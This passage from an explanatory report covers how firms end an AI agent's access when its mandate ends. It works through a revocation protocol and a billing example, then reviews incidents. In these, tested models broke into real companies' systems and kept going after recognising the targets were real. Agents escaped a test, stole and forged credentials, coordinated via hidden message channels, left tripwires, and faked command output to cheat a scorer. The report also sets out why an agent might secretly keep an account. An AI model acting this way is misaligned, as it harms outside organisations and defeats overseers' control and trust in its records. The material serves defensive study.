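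Before letting an agent use an outside service, a firm can ask whether the service is able to list everything it is still doing for the agent, or reject all of it on request. If it can do neither, the firm should expect never to get a "closed" verdict for anything the service can do outside the firm's own systems.

### Tests of the protocol

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran it through 17 cases, with the expected outcome of each fixed in advance. All 17 matched. The most informative cases compared three ways of stopping an action that a separate process had already scheduled. The process acknowledged a request to cancel and then attempted the action anyway:

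| What the controller did | Result |
|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation only | The action took effect in both cases |
| Sent a cancellation and made the cut | The action took effect in the one case tested |
| Sent a cancellation, made the cut and installed the fence | The fence rejected the action in both cases |

The timing was the same in all three cases, so the fence caused the difference. The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded the records before the cut. In two other cases, some evidence was missing, and the verdict was correctly "cannot tell".

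A second program, which had its own list of expected outcomes and didn't use the first program's code, checked the records, or traces, of all 17 cases. Zhu and Wang then gave it 44 traces that they had altered, for instance by moving a message to after the cut. It rejected all 44, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints in each trace so that a simple check for tampering would have found nothing wrong.

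These results show that the software follows the design in the cases its developers thought of, but the tests used no live provider, network request or real credential, so they don't show that the design would work with real services. A firm would need an adapter for each service to install the fence and collect the evidence, and many services don't currently offer what an adapter would need.

The proof also assumes that the inventory is complete. If nobody recorded that the billing agent had used the charting service, the verifier wouldn't look for evidence from that service and could wrongly issue a "closed" verdict. Because the protocol requires evidence from every recorded system, one that stays offline can prevent a "closed" verdict indefinitely.

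### Bounded Agent Closure

Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, describes a method called Bounded Agent Closure. A firm first declares what "closed" has to mean for a particular agent, and a verifier then compares the submitted evidence with that declaration. According to Zhu and Wang, the evidence covers authority, execution, commitments and operational state.

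The two methods complement each other. Zhu and Wang's protocol makes the cut, installs the fences and collects evidence from each system. Lee's verifier can't shut anything down and only examines evidence that somebody else has collected, but it appears to cover more of what a firm cares about. Root-scoped quiescence doesn't establish whether a task reached its goal, while a declaration under Lee's method could presumably require that somebody has taken over the agent's unfinished promises.

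Lee's approach is probably easier for most firms to start with, because a firm can write down its conditions for closing a mandate and check them by hand long before it has fences on all its systems. But the verdict covers only what the firm declares in scope. A firm that declares only its login system could get a clean result while the nightly export keeps running.

### Closing the billing mandate

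Suppose the firm has kept creation records and put fences on both databases and its e-mail program. The accounting system is an outside service. At 17:00 on day 10, the firm makes the cut and follows the seven steps. The head of billing wants to keep the nightly export and still wants readers to hear about the move, but she no longer needs the webhook.

| Item | What the firm does | Verdict at 17:30 on day 10 | Verdict at 09:00 on day 11 |
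|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tokens | Revokes them and tests them at each service | Closed | Closed |
| Sub-agent | Revokes its token and stops its process | Closed. The databases refuse its old token | Closed |
| Nightly export | Disables it, then restarts it under a new owner in billing | Not closed. Nobody has accepted ownership yet | Closed. It ran at 02:00 on the new owner's authority |
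| Service account and key | Keeps the account, replaces the key and reduces the permissions | Not closed. The old key is still attached to the account | Closed. The old key fails and the new one works |
| Webhook | Deletes it and changes the shared secret | Cannot tell. The accounting service may still have alerts to process | Cannot tell. The supplier hasn't replied |
| 400 e-mails | Sends 368 under a new approval and deletes 30 with altered links. Two were already on their way | Not closed. The firm has confirmation for only one of those two | Closed. The mail server's log confirms the other |

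A closed item may still exist. The nightly export still runs but no longer depends on anything the billing agent had. The 368 e-mails also still go out after the end of the mandate, because the head of billing has reapproved the same texts and recipients on her own authority. She couldn't do this for the 30 e-mails whose links the agent had changed, so somebody has to write to those recipients separately.

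The mandate as a whole is "not closed" at 17:30 because three items have known problems. By the next morning it is "cannot tell" because of the webhook. The new database numbered its alerts, and the last one sent was 5,318. If the supplier confirms that it has processed or discarded every alert up to that number, the firm can mark both the webhook and the mandate closed. If the supplier can't confirm this, the head of billing may decide that a few old alerts can't do much harm, but the record should still read "cannot tell", with her name next to the decision.

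### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance agrees that firms should remove an agent's access when its mandate ends, but it gives little detail on how to check that they have. According to Kovrr, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, ranks "improper offboarding" as the largest risk for non-human identities such as service accounts and keys. OWASP's separate list for AI agents describes ten risks and how to reduce them, but Otsuka and colleagues found that it doesn't specify authorization controls that a firm could implement directly.

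NIST has not yet produced a procedure for closing an agent's mandate. The project that Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed belongs to its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples with companies. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the proposal in April 2026 and found that it named five areas of focus but gave no implementation guidance. They also found no single standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity. In August, NIST was still arguing in general terms that agents need a strong identity foundation.

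The OpenID Foundation's white paper, which is advice and not a standard, comes closer to the seven steps. South writes that offboarding an agent should be a structured, verifiable process in which the firm removes the agent's identifier from every access list and either transfers or shuts down the resources the agent owns. South also warns that an identity the firm has only revoked may keep its registration and its trusted links to other systems.

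Australia's standard for AI in government is more specific and uses the word "must". Its section *Decommission* requires agencies to securely decommission or repurpose all computing resources dedicated to an AI system. For agents, this includes shutting down their processes, decommissioning their data and memory, and removing or repurposing the tools, logs and resources unique to each one. The items for agents don't mention credentials, scheduled jobs or work that other systems have already accepted. An agency that took the reference to logs to mean deleting them during the shutdown would lose its evidence that the shutdown worked.

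Without a standard to certify against, a buyer has to test a product's claims directly. Kovrr suggests asking the vendor to shut down a live agent and show how long it takes, and asking whether disabling an agent ever locks out a person. If it does, the agent is using that person's credentials. The buyer could also have the agent schedule a job before the demonstration and check whether the job still runs afterwards.

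## How the controls hold against theft, error and an agent that tries to keep access

The billing agent left its export and service account behind while carrying out its mandate, and nobody stole its credentials. Cases from 2025 and 2026 were worse. In one, a thief used tokens that companies had granted to a chat agent. In others, agents taking tests broke into outside companies' systems. These cases also help with the harder question of whether an agent might keep its access on purpose.

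### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to other services, such as the customer database Salesforce, by granting it OAuth tokens. In August 2025, a thief used those tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an advisory from Google, give the following dates:

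| August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8th | Earliest known use of the stolen tokens at Salesforce |
| 9th | The thief uses tokens for another product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 18th | Latest use at Salesforce that the advisory mentions |
| 20th | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
| 28th | Google confirms the theft of the Drift Email tokens, which it has revoked, and tells customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised |

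The revocation came 12 days after the first known use. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of over 700 potentially impacted organisations. Later accounts tend to omit "potentially". A blog post by Okta, for example, describes attackers infiltrating over 700 organisations.

The age of the tokens is less certain. Okta's post says many were months old, but Larsen and colleagues give no ages, and Okta has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells products that shorten credentials' lives. Okta also says the thief first broke into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. If that is right, the thief had at least five weeks to prepare before using the tokens.

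Short-lived access tokens would probably have made little difference, because the thief had refresh tokens too. A cap on renewals would have helped more by forcing Drift's customers to reapprove old connections. A narrower scope might have helped most. A chat agent probably needs to look up only one customer at a time, so a limit on bulk exports would hardly have affected its work. Key-bound tokens would have stopped the thief only if Salesloft had kept the keys somewhere the thief couldn't reach. Salesloft also resembled a credential broker, because one break-in exposed the tokens of hundreds of customers.

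Revoking the tokens ended the exports but not necessarily the thief's access. Larsen and colleagues believe the thief mainly wanted credentials, and they saw the thief search the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Any credentials found this way would have kept working after 20 August until their owners replaced them. The advisory recommends that customers search their own records for exposed secrets, but it doesn't report whether the thief used any.

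The first revocation was also incomplete. Salesloft initially indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected, but Google confirmed the Drift Email theft eight days later. The thief deleted the export jobs, but the logs remained intact, which helped investigators.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations.

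| Model | What it obtained | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company's application and infrastructure credentials, and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data | The model recognised in every run that the systems were real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's credentials, which it used to reach more of that company's systems | The public registry PyPI removed the package that the model had published there |
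| An internal research model | Access to one company's application, partly through exposed credentials | The model concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 registered an e-mail account and a PyPI account to publish the package. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI removed the package, which stopped new downloads but didn't affect the credentials the model had already taken.

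Anthropic says it is working to repair the damage with the organisations it has reached. It doesn't say whether the security company has replaced its stolen credentials, what happened to the two accounts that Mythos 5 registered, or how the other 14 systems were affected.

The earliest incidents were in April, and Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it had reached had noticed anything. A key stolen in April could have worked for three months before its owner heard about the theft, whereas a one-hour token would have expired the same day.

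The agents had finished their runs long before anyone investigated. SC Media's column warns that short-lived agents leave investigators with only the evidence that somebody preserved at the time. Anthropic found the break-ins because it had kept the transcripts.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that they relied on several kinds of credentials:

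- a shared credential that OpenAI had given its agents for downloading software packages from an internal server
- 14 Hugging Face users' tokens, which an agent found in a public dataset
- Hugging Face's own secrets, including credentials for its cloud accounts, code repositories, private network and messaging system
- administrator tokens for OpenAI's package server, which agents forged after stealing the server's signing key

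OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials before the attack on Hugging Face even began:

1. **26 June.** Agents turn the shared credential into administrator access to the package server and create two administrator accounts.
2. **27 June.** A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test. They advise that it doesn't have to stop.
3. **5 July.** After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over the server. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. The rebuilt server no longer gives new agents the shared credential, and the tests resume on 7 July.
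4. **8 July.** Agents reach the internet through a different flaw in the rebuilt server.
5. **11 to 13 July.** Agents break into Hugging Face. On the 13th, they also steal the package server's signing key.
6. **19 July.** Agents running a different model find the key material that earlier agents left on the server, and use it to make themselves administrators.
7. **20 July.** Staff remove 22 administrator accounts and six running programs that agents had created, and disable 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

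Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the report as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The revocation on 5 July cancelled the old credentials, but the agents could still look for new ones. OpenAI closed the first way out but hadn't found a second, which the agents found within two days of the rebuild. Revocation works much better when the firm also stops the agent, or at least closes the route it used to get access.

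The events of 19 July are the clearest example of access that outlasts an agent. Someone who holds a signing key can forge new tokens, so revoking one doesn't end their access. As OpenAI puts it, the agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target". A search for leftover accounts, jobs and processes could have missed the key material, because it was data in a cache. After any incident in which an agent may have read a signing key, the firm has to replace the key, which invalidates every token signed with it. OpenAI had no reason to do this before the 19th because it hadn't yet discovered the theft.

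Revoking credentials also doesn't remove behaviour that a model has learned. OpenAI had trained its research model during a period when agents could leave each other messages on the package server, and on 8 July agents running this model found a new way to do so on the rebuilt server. OpenAI eventually had to shut down the models themselves. Its staff reported that all workloads for this family of models were closed by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

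OpenAI's report doesn't say what became of the 14 users' tokens. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' stored files. On 9 July, agents also obtained one-year tokens for the package server. The report doesn't mention revoking them, but OpenAI later removed the server from the research environment, which would have made the tokens useless there.

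Both companies were testing how well models could hack and had turned off safeguards that they use in their products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary task, such as moving billing reports, would go this far.

### Why an agent might keep its access

A working account helps an agent with almost any goal, whether that is moving reports or passing a test. An agent that plans ahead may therefore have a reason to keep its access even if nobody gave it that goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can make the same intermediate steps useful.

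Suppose the billing agent interprets its task as ensuring that readers always find correct reports. At 16:50 on day 10, it is about to lose its access and won't be able to correct an error found on day 11. A second service account with an unremarkable name would help it correct such errors. If it instead interprets its task as moving as many reports as possible by 17:00, the account would be useless to it.

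The argument applies only to an agent that has a goal extending past the end of its mandate and plans that far ahead. It can also fail if the agent expects to be caught, or if training has made it treat the end date as part of the goal. The agent doesn't need to expect to survive, because it may leave something behind for other agents to use.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the Hugging Face incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents deliberately set up tripwires, durable objects that sent information to the others after the agent that made them had stopped running. Other agents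 ruined their own chances of passing in order to run experiments for the group, and one handed its work to a successor with a larger budget.

A short summary by Greenblatt (2026), also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists the reasons agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. One was to obtain infrastructure or credentials that the group could share, which is quite close to what the argument predicts.

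But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for a narrower reason, which was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could make a cheated answer pass. The agents could already work out the answers within hours of setting up their message board, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report, published the same day as the METR account, still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. The METR account seems more convincing because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. In both accounts, the agents wanted access in order to pass the test.

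Other evidence also makes a lasting motive seem less likely. According to Greenblatt, the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In a June progress report, METR (2026) concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. Anthropic saw no model "pursuing a goal of its own" in its incidents, although it was judging its own models and was still discussing an outside review with METR.

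This evidence has gaps. METR reached its June conclusion before the Hugging Face attack, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered only one month. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, so their findings don't cover 19 July, when agents used key material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI doesn't say whether the earlier agents left it for others to find or just didn't delete it. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acted.

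The evidence so far shows agents seeking access to finish a task, but doesn't establish that any of them wanted to keep it for its own sake. The difference matters less to a firm closing a mandate, because it has to find and remove a spare account whatever the agent's reason for creating it.

Knowing the motive does help predict when trouble is likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's trials. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work. A firm should therefore give an agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish, and treat a long series of failed attempts as a reason to review its access.

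### Enforcement outside the model

If the model decides which actions are permitted, anyone who gains control of the model also controls the permissions. Dantuluri and Sundi tried four attacks on an agent that had one broad token and relied on its own reasoning to decide what it could do, and all four succeeded.

Anthropic's incidents show that things can go wrong without an attacker. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then wrongly persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognized that it wasn't in a simulation but continued anyway. A check in the outside company's systems wouldn't have depended on what either model believed.

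Training and instructions still help a great deal. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding agent in preliminary experiments, their tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its level in the research set-up. But the same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the 14 users' tokens and shared them. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. This is a useful extra check, but the reviewing model can make mistakes too.

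Enforcement outside the model still depends on other assumptions. Dantuluri and Sundi assume that nobody compromises the systems that issue and check tokens. OpenAI's agents compromised such a system by stealing the package server's signing key, and the server then accepted tokens they had forged. The checks therefore have to be out of the agent's reach as well as outside the model.

Every route also has to have a check. OpenAI blocked its agents' direct access to the internet, but they got there through a server that they were supposed to use. Anthropic and its testing partner didn't know that their test machines had a route to the internet at all. Even a small chance of missing a check adds up. Suppose that a firm's systems offer an agent 50 routes, and that each independently has a 1% chance of lacking a check. The chance that all of them are covered is

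```
0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61
```

so there is a 39% chance of at least one gap. An ordinary program would probably never use it. An agent that is searching for a way through might well find it, particularly if thousands of copies are trying and sharing what they learn. Covering 99% of routes is thus good protection against accidents but much weaker protection against a determined agent.

The other assumption is that the inventory is complete, and the Drift Email tokens and OpenAI's overlooked model version show how easily something gets left out. An agent may also falsify the records behind the firm's inventory. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made a command's recorded output differ from what the command would have produced. These were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs that its graders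 and monitors use. Even so, they are another reason to have the database, not the agent, write the creation records.

### How many organisations do this

Surveys don't give a reliable answer. SC Media's column cites a Cloud Security Alliance study of agent identities, and Okta's post gives the share of organisations with no formal process for revoking long-lived credentials. Neither article gives the sample, the survey's sponsor or the question's wording, so their percentages aren't worth repeating.

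The wording matters because a firm could truthfully answer that it has a formal process for retiring software accounts even if nobody has ever applied it to an agent. The firm would learn more by listing the agents it retired in the past three months, testing their old credentials, and looking for jobs and accounts that those agents created. The share of retired agents with a credential, job or account still active directly measures how well the process works, at least for the agents and systems the firm knows about.
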